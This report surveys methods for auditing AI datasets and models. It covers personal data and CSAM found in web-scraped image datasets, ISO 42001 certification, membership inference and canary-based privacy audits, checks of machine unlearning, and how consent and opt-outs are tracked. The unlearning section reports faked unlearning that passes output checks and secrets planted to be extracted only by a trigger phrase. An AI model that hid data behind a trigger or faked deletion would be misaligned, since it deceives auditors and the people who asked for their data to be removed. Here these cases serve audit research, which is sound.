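It is less clear how much they changed. In its press release, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the companies implemented its recommended actions. It claimed less in the full report, which states that the ICO followed up with certain organisations that had significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" the recommendations. One company quoted in the press release was still working on its changes. The report's wording is probably safer to rely on, and it supports the claim that companies acted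 on the findings but not that the harms ended.

The number of recommendations doesn't show how many problems the auditors missed. Companies that volunteer for an audit may also have better practices than those that refuse.

The ICO considers guesses about candidates' ethnicity too inaccurate for monitoring bias and says that using them doesn't comply with data protection law. This complicates fairness audits that rely on such guesses. Providers could estimate only broad categories, such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and generally couldn't show that the estimates were reliable. The ICO told them to ask candidates directly, which is more accurate, but many candidates may not answer.

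### Searching the contents of CommonPool

Nobody can look at every item in a dataset of billions, so auditors take a sample, use software to flag suspicious items, have people check them, and estimate the total number in the dataset. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) did this with DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images for training AI models. Its curators collected the images from the web and released the dataset as a table of links, so each user has to download the images.

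The researchers randomly sampled 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the dataset. They extracted text from the images and ran Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that detects personal information, on it and the captions. Presidio flagged possible government ID numbers in about 4,100 captions and in the text of about 2,800 images. Many of its detections were false alarms, such as random strings of digits, so the researchers counted only the detections they had confirmed by eye.

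They confirmed images of credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates, including a child's passport. For these documents they give examples rather than an estimated total. For résumés and cover letters they went further:

| Stage | Images left |
|---|---|
| Text contained a term such as "resume" or "cover letter" | 3,770 |
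| Image could still be downloaded | 3,634 |
| Legible document that was not clearly fake | 805 |
| At least three details matched a real person's online presence | 168 |

If the auditor confirms *k* items in a random sample of *n* from a dataset of *N*, the estimated total is

*k* × *N* / *n* = 168 × 12.8 billion / 12.8 million = 168,000

For rare items, the random variation in *k* is about √*k*, so a 95% interval is roughly *k* ± 1.96√*k*. That gives 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues report a wider interval of 136,000 to 200,000 because they adjusted for making several estimates at once.

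The interval accounts only for sampling error. The estimate could be too low because the search terms missed some résumés, and a real person may have no public profile to match. If all 805 legible documents belonged to real people, the estimate would be about 805,000. However, these figures count images, and the same résumé can appear on several websites, so the number of people is smaller.

#### Faces that the blurring missed

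To protect people's privacy, CommonPool's curators ran a face detector over the images, and the download software blurs the detected faces unless the user turns this off. In the curators' own test, the detector found about 91% of faces.

Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the first detector had found none. The researchers checked these images by hand and confirmed human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or mistakes. That rate implies that the blurring missed human faces in 100 million to 119 million images in the full dataset. This estimate excludes images with faces that both detectors missed.

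Most of these faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20, so many would be hard to recognise from the image alone. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and some showed faces clearly.

An auditor who read only the documentation would have learned little of this. The curators had correctly warned that the dataset was highly likely to contain sensitive data, but they did not indicate how much or what kind.

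Removing the material is also difficult. Users had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets more than two million times, and deleting a link from the table doesn't remove it from the downloaded copies. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked, but their captions were still in the table and earlier users may have kept the images.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Random sampling works badly for finding very rare material. LAION-5B, an earlier dataset from the non-profit LAION, contained about 5.85 billion links to images, and developers trained versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it for child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that the search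 found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts validated 1,008. A random sample of one link in a thousand would have contained about one validated image on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

Thiel therefore searched where such images were most likely to be. He started with links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe and checked them with PhotoDNA, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Most US researchers cannot legally view this material, so the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to, validated the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones and checked those too.

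The search for similar images led to many more matches. In one segment of the dataset, the first check produced 27 matches, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. A search for images similar to those found 2,773 more candidates, of which about 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched another 88.

Thiel called the total a significant undercount because fingerprint databases are incomplete, many links had died and the classifier was not very accurate. The total was still far more than others had found. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, where the dataset was available, had written that people had spent a lot of time looking for such material and found none. LAION-5B also had a published description, the *Datasheet for LAION-5B dataset*, which covers matters such as why LAION created it, but no such document can establish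 what billions of links lead to.

#### What LAION removed

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to LAION (2024), it compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links from child protection organisations, along with others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that outside experts had validated. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information, although it could confirm the problem for only some of them.

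LAION then removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset, that had both a very high "unsafe" score and suspicious keywords. Nearly all of these were probably false alarms, which is acceptable here because losing a harmless link matters little. Removing so many entries also prevents anyone from finding the illegal links by comparing the old and new versions.

LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound, because many of them were probably dead, and says this figure refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. But the figure covers only material the child protection organisations already knew about. LAION also used exact fingerprints, which change if someone resizes or recompresses an image. Only 1,714 of the 3,114 fingerprints Thiel supplied matched anything, so exact matching may have missed images that his broader search found.

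LAION asked users to delete or clean their copies of the original dataset but could not force them to. Cleaning the dataset also did not change models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the clean-up and called for withdrawing models that could still produce abuse imagery. The company Runway removed one of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, about eight months after his report.

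### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some organisations hire a certification body to audit how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must assess risks and possible effects on people, decide how to handle them, check its own performance and correct problems. The standard also lists controls for the origin, quality and preparation of data, and an organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

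The certification auditor first reviews the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. These audits can catch failures such as an impact assessment that nobody has updated since 2019.

However, the standard sets no maximum error rate or limit on how much personal data a dataset may contain, and the auditor doesn't have to search the data. The organisation largely decides which risks are acceptable. Some of the recruitment companies that the ICO audited knew that unbalanced training data could make their tools biased, and accepted the risk without reducing it. A company could document such a decision properly, follow its own procedures and still sell a biased tool.

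Good management can also fail to prevent harm that nobody knowingly accepted. CommonPool's curators identified a privacy risk, chose a safeguard, tested it and published the results, which is much of what a management system requires. The safeguard still missed at least 100 million images with faces. A customer who relies on a certificate should therefore also ask for test results, and check which products the certificate covers, because an organisation can choose to have only part of its work certified.

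## Privacy audits

A privacy audit tests whether someone with access to a model, or to text it has generated, could learn about individual records in its training data. A model can expose these records even if the company that trained it obtained the data lawfully and stored them securely.

### Why a model can reveal its training data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the training text more probable. Most of what the model learns is general, such as how business emails usually begin. But general knowledge doesn't help predict a stranger's phone number, so the model can only get better at predicting the number by memorising it.

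Repetition makes memorisation much more likely. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) measured how much better a small language model predicted a planted record after training on it than after training without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average improvement was 0.007 when the record appeared once, 0.18 when it appeared four times and 0.55 when it appeared eight times.

### Membership inference and extraction

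In membership inference, an auditor who already has a record tries to tell whether it was in the training data. This can be harmful by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's record was included reveals a diagnosis. (Rights holders can use the same kind of test to look for unauthorised use of their work.)

The simplest version flags any record to which the model gives a high probability. This works poorly because some records are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. The auditor therefore compares the model with a reference model that didn't train on the record. If a company took an existing model and fine-tuned it, meaning that it trained the model further on its own data, the original model can serve as the reference:

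score = ln P(record | fine-tuned model) − ln P(record | original model)

A standard phrase scores near zero because both models predict it well. A record that has become about 150 times more probable scores 5.

More compute-intensive tests train many reference models without the record to measure how much its score varies by chance. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) compared tests with and without reference models on image classifiers. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a simple test without them detected 23% of the training images they were looking for, and a test with reference models detected 97%. An auditor using the simple test would have badly underestimated the leakage.

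Extraction is a harder test, in which the auditor prompts the model to reproduce a record. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, give a model the first 50 tokens of a record and check whether it completes the next 10, allowing a few small differences. They subtract the number of successes on records the model never saw, because a model can guess some endings. A successful extraction is usually more serious than a correct membership guess, because the attacker learns something new.

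### Planting canaries

An auditor rarely knows in advance which real records are most at risk. The standard solution is to plant artificial records, called canaries, and see whether they leak:

1. Generate a set of canaries, such as fictional emails.
2. Choose half of them at random and insert them into the training data.
3. Train the model as usual.
4. Score both the inserted and the held-out canaries with the same test.
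5. Pick a cut-off and compare how many canaries of each kind score above it.

The share of inserted canaries above the cut-off is the test's detection rate, and the share of held-out canaries above it is the false alarm rate. The random choice in the second step matters because it leaves training as the only systematic difference between the two halves. Canaries also contain nobody's real data, so the auditor can inspect them freely. (Outside auditors can't plant canaries, but can sometimes use random strings that the data already contain.)

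### Differential privacy and what an audit can prove about it

Some developers train with differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. Suppose two datasets *D* and *D*′ differ by one person's record. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

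The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less difference one record can make. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%. At ε = 8, the same change could make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely. The second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits how far each record can move the model's weights in one step and adds random noise.

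The definition applies to every outcome, including the outcome that a membership test flags the record. If *D* contains the record and *D*′ does not, the probability on the left is the detection rate (TPR, for true positive rate) and the one on the right is the false alarm rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ exp(ε) × FPR + δ

Solving for ε gives the audit bound:

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

Suppose a test detects 30% of inserted canaries at a false alarm rate of 1%, and δ is close to zero. Then ε is at least ln(0.30 / 0.01) = ln 30, or about 3.4. If the developer had promised an ε of 2, the proof or the code would have to contain a mistake.

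Many auditors now report a Gaussian privacy parameter, μ, instead. It treats the test as if the scores of held-out canaries followed a normal distribution centred on 0, and those of inserted canaries followed the same distribution centred on μ. With Φ⁻¹ as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution,

μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR) = −0.52 − (−2.33) ≈ 1.8

An advantage of μ is that it depends less on the cut-off than the bound on ε does. With μ at 1.8, a looser cut-off that allows 10% false alarms would detect about 70% of inserted canaries. The bound on ε would then fall to ln 7, or about 1.9, even though the model and the test are the same.

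#### Sampling error

The rates in these formulas are true probabilities, but an auditor only has estimates of them. To claim a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence, the auditor has to use a low estimate of the detection rate and a high estimate of the false alarm rate. Suppose the auditor runs 100 independent trials with the record and 100 without, and measures a detection rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The true rates could plausibly be as close as 21% and 5.4%, so the auditor can only claim that ε is at least 1.4. With 3,000 trials of each kind and the same measured rates, the auditor can claim that ε is at least about 3.0.

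A small audit therefore can't reveal severe leakage. With 100 trials of each kind, even a test that made no mistakes would support a bound of only 3.3.

#### Why a low result doesn't prove privacy

An audit gives a lower bound on ε, unlike a mathematical proof, which gives an upper bound. If an audit finds that ε is at least 0.5, the true value could be 0.5 or 50. A stronger test, a more memorable canary or a larger sample might raise the bound. Mitchell and colleagues therefore call low measured leakage necessary but often not sufficient for privacy, and recommend also training with differential privacy.

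Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of test matters. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with different levels of protection and applied two membership tests. The stronger test used a reference model they trained the same way on a different part of the fine-tuning data, while the weaker one used the original model. The table gives the average AUROC over four fine-tuning methods.

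| Promised ε | Stronger test, text like the original training data | Stronger test, other text | Weaker test, text like the original training data | Weaker test, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

At an ε of 8, the weaker test did little better than guessing, while the stronger one still found considerable leakage. Marek and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data leak more when they resemble the model's original training data. The averages support this, but when they fine-tuned only the model's last layer with an ε of 8, the unfamiliar text leaked more.

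The stronger test's results at an ε of 0.1 look too high, because that guarantee caps the AUROC at about 0.525 when δ is negligible. If the training code was correct, part of the apparent leakage must come from something else, such as chance, a difference between the two groups of records, or clues from the reference model about which records belonged to which group.

### Auditing in one training run

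Independent trials traditionally required training the model hundreds of times, which is too expensive for a large model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) replaces the many runs with many canaries in a single run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once, and scores all the canaries. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and makes no guess about the rest.

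If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the chance that any guess is right to

exp(ε) / [exp(ε) + 1]

If a record had an even chance of being included in the training data, an auditor's chance of guessing correctly whether it was included is at most 73% for an ε of 1 and 98% for an ε of 4. Steinke and colleagues proved that an auditor who makes many guesses is no more likely to reach a given number of correct ones than if each guess were independently correct with this probability. An auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right can therefore claim with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6.

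In their own test on an image classifier, the researchers showed that ε was at least 1.8, while the proof guaranteed it was at most 4, so the true value could be anywhere between the two. Adding the canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

One-run audits tend to underestimate leakage for two reasons. Canaries in the same run can interfere with each other, which makes each one harder to detect (*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, 2025). The auditor also has no reference models trained without each canary. Rita and colleagues measured the effect of lacking reference models by comparing three audits of the same classifiers, which were trained with differential privacy. The original one-run method gave an average ε of 1.29. They raised the estimate to 1.78 by comparing each canary with similar artificial images, including their scores at an early stage of training. With reference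 models, the estimate was 2.99.

Better statistics can recover some of the loss. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), for example, proves that canary scores approach a normal distribution under certain conditions and builds a one-run audit on that result.

### What leaked from a model trained on Enron's emails

Mitchell and colleagues at Google fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open language model, on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron. For each type of canary they tested, they inserted 3,000 canaries into the training data and held out another 3,000. In the main experiments, each inserted canary appeared ten times, so canaries made up 6.4% of the training data.

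Their new canaries were fictional Enron emails that a version of Gemma wrote at different temperatures. Raising the temperature makes a model choose improbable words more often. At 0.8 the emails looked ordinary, at 2 they turned into nonsense after a few sentences, and at 3 they were mostly a jumble of words from different languages. For comparison, they also used real emails, real openings with generated endings, repeated pairs of unusual tokens, filled-in templates of personal details, and random tokens.

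The high-temperature canaries were the easiest to detect. With ten copies of each, the test perfectly separated the strongest ones from the held-out canaries. Fully random tokens worked worse unless they appeared 30 times, probably because this form of fine-tuning changes too little of the model to store them. Temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 worked best for extraction, which requires the model to produce the text, not just recognise it.

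The choice of canary could change the audit's result. In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model with a tiny amount of privacy noise and one copy of each canary. They consider a μ above 1.35 concerning, a threshold equivalent to detecting 75% of inserted canaries at a 25% false alarm rate. Only their generated canaries produced a μ above that threshold, so an auditor using any of the older types would have passed the model.

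#### Leakage through synthetic data

Some organisations keep a model private and release only synthetic records that it generates. Earlier audits looked for generated records that resembled a canary or shared its word pairs. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that a canary could also slightly shift the wording of the whole synthetic dataset, in ways no single record would reveal.

To test this, they had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails and trained a fresh copy of the original Gemma on them. They then scored the canaries with this second model, which had never seen the real emails or the canaries. The results for canaries with ten copies were:

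| Canary | μ from word pairs | μ from the second model | Detected by the second model at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 17.2% |
| Generated, temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 32.7% |
| Generated, temperature 3 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 24.3% |
| Real opening, generated ending | 0.27 | 2.04 | 17.2% |
| Real email | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2.4% |

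The older test detected almost no leakage in synthetic data that leaked a good deal. The values of μ are estimates rather than guaranteed lower bounds, because the researchers used the cut-off that gave the highest result. The researchers could also reconstruct the endings of some canaries from the synthetic data. Releasing only the data still gave considerably more protection than releasing the model.

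Repetition mattered a lot here too. With three copies of each canary, the highest μ was 0.70, and the second model detected at most 2.8% of canaries at a 1% false alarm rate. The strong results therefore apply more to information that occurs many times, such as a signature or a message quoted in a long thread, than to a single email.

### How the design of a canary changes the reading

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, varied the canaries instead of the test. The researchers fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers. Each canary added a name and a four-digit code, which the model had to repeat in its answer.

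They measured leakage by exposure. The auditor hides the code, ranks all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gives them, and computes

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the true code)

Exposure is 13.29 if the true code ranks first and 1 if it ranks in the middle, as it would on average by chance.

When the code was also visible in the customer's question during training, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code instead of memorising it. When the code was not visible in the question, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 within 16 appearances. If a company trains on documents whose answers contain details missing from the questions, testing with canaries that show the code in the question could give it false reassurance.

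The other canaries also affected the result. Median exposure for codes that appeared four times was 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but 13.29 when some other canaries appeared more often. In a different model, moving eight appearances from the start of training to the end doubled median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. So an audit result is good evidence only about real records that appear in similar ways. Schwarzschild and colleagues advise auditors to test secrets both visible and hidden, and to vary the timing and mix of canaries.

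### Memorisation and extraction are different

A model may produce a secret without having memorised it if the secret is easy to guess. Che and colleagues worked out how random a secret must be to rule this out. If a model has an ε of *E* and negligible δ, the chance of extracting a secret in *m* guesses is at most exp(*E*) times the chance of guessing it without the model. To keep that chance below a tolerated risk *t* of 50% or less, it is enough for the secret to have

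*H* = *E* × log₂(*e*) + log₂(*m* / *t*)

bits of randomness, where *e* is about 2.718 and each extra bit halves the probability of the best guess. For an ε of 4, one guess and a tolerated risk of 10%, *H* is 9.09 bits, or odds of about 1 in 546. A random birthday (8.5 bits) falls below this threshold and a random four-digit PIN (13.3 bits) is above it.

They tested the threshold on a small language model that they had trained with an ε of 4. Guessing alone reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below the threshold and none of the 39 above it, though with so few canaries the true rate above the threshold could be as high as 7.4%. The model leaked no canaries in either group, so an auditor who counted correct guesses below the threshold as leaks would have been wrong. Comparing inserted canaries with held-out ones, as Mitchell and colleagues do, reduces this problem.

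A model can also memorise data that an audit fails to extract. Che and colleagues built data in which the true secret was one of 256 about equally plausible continuations. A membership test separated the secrets from unrelated text perfectly, but the researchers recovered only 1 of 16 with 16 guesses per secret, as expected by chance.

The opposite case is more dangerous. Che and colleagues also trained models to reproduce a secret after one particular phrase but not after the opening words of the record it belonged to. With the phrase, extraction succeeded at least 98% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best ordinary membership tests detected nearly all secrets of 16 tokens but only 8% to 23% of secrets of one or two tokens. Tests with specially trained reference models detected both short and long secrets. The researchers built these models deliberately, so the result doesn't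 show that such hidden secrets are common. But an auditor needs to run both extraction and membership tests, because an extraction test with one prompt is weak evidence about what other prompts would extract.

### Checking that a model has forgotten

European data protection law lets people demand the deletion of their data in some circumstances. A developer can remove a record's influence from a trained model by retraining it without that record, but doing this for every request would be far too expensive for a large model. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods that adjust the existing model, for example by training it to give the unwanted text a lower probability.

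Auditors often check unlearning with membership inference. They score the deleted records alongside records the model never trained on. If the scores separate the two groups no better than chance, with an AUROC near 0.5, the auditors conclude that the unlearning worked.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tried this check on models they had retrained without the records, so it should have passed. On a collection of scientific abstracts, the AUROC was 0.47 and the check passed. On a collection of books, the AUROC was 0.12 for one model and 0.26 for another, so the check wrongly reported that deletion had failed. The comparison books probably differed from the deleted ones in ways unrelated to the deletion. When the researchers replaced the comparison books with unused books from the same source as the deleted ones, the second model's AUROC rose to 0.52.

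The check can also pass a model that is simply broken. Gulati and Wunder tried one unlearning method at seven strengths on the abstracts, and four of those strengths brought the average AUROC close to 0.5. But those four also made the model at least 12 times worse at predicting text it was supposed to keep, as measured by perplexity. They therefore required a method to bring the membership score near chance, change the model's predictions mainly for the deleted records, and preserve its general ability. They tested versions of three unlearning methods on the abstracts, and none met all three requirements, though they used only small models and a limited range of settings.

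#### Passing the check with the secret still inside

A model can also pass a privacy check because the check doesn't use the prompts that would reveal the data. Che and colleagues planted secrets in two language models and ran unlearning until the models passed a typical check, which tried to extract each secret using only the opening of its original record. With a different prompt, one of the secrets was still recoverable in every model they tested.

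Other researchers have recovered deleted content without planting anything. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing how a model selects its next words can bring back supposedly forgotten private information. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), further training on harmless text revived forgotten content, which should not happen in a model that never learned it. Both results suggest that some unlearning methods suppress information rather than remove it.

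A provider could also fake unlearning. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) did this with image classifiers without changing the models' internal representations. The fakes passed checks of the models' outputs about 97% of the time, but a check that compared the internal representations rejected over 99% of them.

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) examines what evidence a provider could give someone who requested deletion. The test compares the model's probabilities before and after unlearning, which should drop sharply for the deleted data and hardly at all for the rest. None of the eleven unlearning methods tested provided this evidence while also forgetting the data, preserving the model's abilities and hiding the deletion from outsiders.

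Their own remedy scores better but is hard to accept as deletion. It drafts every answer with the original model, which was trained on the data to be deleted, and rejects drafts that resemble that data. This may keep users from seeing the data, but the provider still runs a model that contains it.

An auditor can make such failures less likely by trying several prompts and ways of generating text, briefly retraining the model on harmless data, and inspecting its internal representations where access allows. Gulati and Wunder also recommend retraining a few models without the deleted records to confirm that the check detects genuine deletion. A provider would need to do this retraining only when validating the check, not for every request.

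Checks that compare the models from before and after deletion create a privacy risk, because they can reveal whose data the provider removed. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, the two best tests of this kind separated deleted from retained records with an AUROC above 0.99. They project that if one record were deleted for every 100 retained, between 37% and 79% of the records these tests flagged would actually have been deleted. The tests would then be too unreliable to identify everyone who asked for deletion, but someone who obtained both models and a list of candidates could still learn a lot.

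## Tracking consent to the use of data and likeness

A consent audit checks whether people or rights holders permitted a use of their data, work or likeness. For each item, the auditor has to establish:

- who had the right to give permission
- which uses they agreed to
- when they agreed
- what they knew at the time
- whether a later withdrawal reached every copy.

Using even one photograph may require permission from several people, and permission from one doesn't cover the others. The photographer usually owns the copyright, and the person in the picture has an interest in how others use their face. A third person may run the website and decide which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to block.

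### Consent, licences and opt-outs

Consent is agreement to a particular use. A licence grants specified rights in a work, often on conditions such as crediting the author. With an opt-out, silence counts as permission until somebody objects, which is why Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) call it "opt-in by default" in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*.

A use can also be lawful without anyone's permission. EU copyright law allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has reserved that use. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports that US courts accepted AI training on copyrighted works as fair use in cases against Anthropic and Meta, but that the companies' alleged use of pirated copies remained in dispute. Data protection law adds requirements for personal data, and consent is only one of the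 legal grounds it recognises. An auditor should therefore report missing consent and unlawful use as separate findings.

### One photograph, from upload to generated image

A photographer might post a portrait on her own website under terms of service that forbid scraping (automated copying). Lee and colleagues traced how images like this end up in CommonPool, the dataset in which Hong and colleagues found résumés and passports.

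1. **Upload.** The photographer's website stores the image file on another company's server, as many sites do.
2. **Crawl.** Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, saves a copy of her page. The dataset's curators extract the image's link and caption from the archive, but not the address of the page.
3. **Release.** The curators publish only the links and captions.
4. **Training.** A developer downloads the portrait and trains a model on it. The model's weights contain no list of photographs or permissions.
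5. **Generation.** The model produces a new portrait with no reference to the old one. If another developer trains on that output, the photographer becomes even harder to trace.

If a dataset lists the address of an image file but not of the page where the image appeared, an auditor can find the terms of the company that stores the file but not the photographer's. About 46% of images from the 50 largest hosts came from content delivery networks or website hosting services, whose terms reveal little about what the photographer allowed. Lee and colleagues recommend publishing the page address with each image, which would take little extra work.

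Lee and colleagues found a copyright notice in the caption, the image's visible text or the metadata of about 2.6% of the English-language samples they could download, which implies about 122 million such samples in the full dataset. They also checked 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 11%.

Software is much worse at finding watermarks on real web images than its test results suggest. On a standard test set, one detector found 96% of watermarked images, with a false alarm rate of about 2.5%. On the 955 CommonPool images, the false alarm rate rose to about 9% and the detector found only 52% of watermarked images, so an auditor who relied on it would miss nearly half.

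#### Permission withdrawn after the crawl

A website's operator can use robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages, to ask crawlers to stay away. In a sample of CommonPool's images, Lee and colleagues found about 314,000 from servers that completely blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so the researchers suspect that the operators withdrew permission after the crawl.

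That is plausible, but some of these blocks may be older. The researchers checked the server that stores the image, whereas Common Crawl reads the page that displays it, which can be on a different server with different rules. An auditor could settle this by looking up archived copies of both servers' rules from the date of the crawl.

In either case, the dataset keeps sending people to those servers. A block on GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, doesn't apply to a dataset user whose download software goes by another name. To show that a withdrawal worked, an organisation would need a record of everyone who received the data, and for public datasets nobody has one. (Removing a photograph's influence from a trained model is a further problem, which privacy audits examine.)

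### Tracing a dataset's licence to its source

Developers often choose datasets by the licence shown on a hosting site. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, checked those licences for 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models. They collected every licence reported for a dataset, then looked for one that its creators had applied to the data, not just to the accompanying code. If they found several, they applied the strictest conditions.

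About 70% of the datasets had no licence listed on each of the three sites they checked. The audit reduced this to 31%. Many of the existing labels were also wrong. Hugging Face, for example, listed 462 datasets as open to commercial use:

| What the audit found | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 |
| No licence found | 164 |
| Only non-commercial or academic use allowed | 122 |

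Contributors had often mistaken the licence for a project's code for a licence to its data.

The audit identified 432 datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face's labels flagged 93 of them (22%), with a false alarm rate of 1%. So a restrictive label is usually right, but a missing or permissive one is poor evidence that a company is allowed to use the data.

Some of the audit's classifications are debatable. It counts OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using the output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence, but those terms may not bind people who got the data from someone else. The audit also relies on what dataset creators reported. If a creator copied text from the web without permission, even a perfectly documented licence for the dataset doesn't provide that permission.

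### Reading opt-outs over time

An auditor can find out what website operators wanted by comparing old and new versions of their robots.txt files and terms of service. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) did this in *Consent in Crisis* for 14,000 web domains used in three large text datasets, using monthly Internet Archive copies from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted text as restricted if the site completely blocked at least one crawler belonging to a major AI developer or a web archive.

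In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the datasets came from restricted sites. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%, and among the largest sources it was 20% to 33%. About 4.5% of sites tried to block Anthropic but listed only crawler names that the company did not recognise, leaving out the one it used.

Websites' written terms were much stricter than their robots.txt files. In C4, one of the three datasets, about 43% of the text (give or take 15 percentage points) came from sites with restrictive terms, but only 5% came from sites whose robots.txt fully blocked a crawler. By these estimates, at least 38% of the text came from sites that had restrictive terms but fully blocked none of these crawlers. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because robots.txt can't express a condition such as "non-commercial use only".

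*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026 and found far fewer conflicts than Longpre and colleagues did in *Consent in Crisis*. In every country, fewer than 0.1% of sites had terms pages that opted out of AI training or data mining. In Germany, counting sites that opted out only in their terms would have added about 5% to the number of opt-outs. The two results are compatible because Longpre and colleagues counted any ban on crawling and gave more weight to sites with more text, while Lawenda counted only explicit objections to mining or training and weighted all sites equally.

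#### Who set the opt-out

An opt-out may not be the site owner's decision. Lawenda compared robots.txt files with the templates of companies that build or host websites. These companies' default settings produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country.

The Czech Republic had the highest share, with 3.82% of sites opting out. The e-commerce platform Shoptet had introduced a default that allows search engines but opts sites out of AI training, apparently in August or September 2026. Without it, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%. Defaults like this applied to 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, whereas at most 2.1% of customers switched on an opt-out themselves.

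A default can protect people who would never find the setting, but it is weak evidence of an informed choice. The law is also unsettled on whether a default counts as the rights holder's decision. In *Kneschke v LAION*, a German case about building an AI dataset, an appeal court attributed an image agency's opt-out to the photographer because the two had a contract. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had not ruled on the case by October 2026.

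Lawenda also tested how many opt-outs an audit can overlook. Researchers often take their list of websites from Common Crawl, which leaves out many sites that block its crawler. On such a list, 2.94% of Slovak sites opted out, compared with 4.30% in a random sample from the country's official domain registry. The Common Crawl list therefore missed about a third of the opt-outs.

### Whether crawlers obey

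Server logs show which crawlers visited a site and what they requested. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, used these logs to test whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt on a busy university website. They changed the file every two weeks, first asking crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then limiting most of them to one section, and finally banning most of them from the site. The table gives the share of requests that complied.

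| Type of visitor | 30-second wait | One section only | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Crawlers collecting AI training data | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
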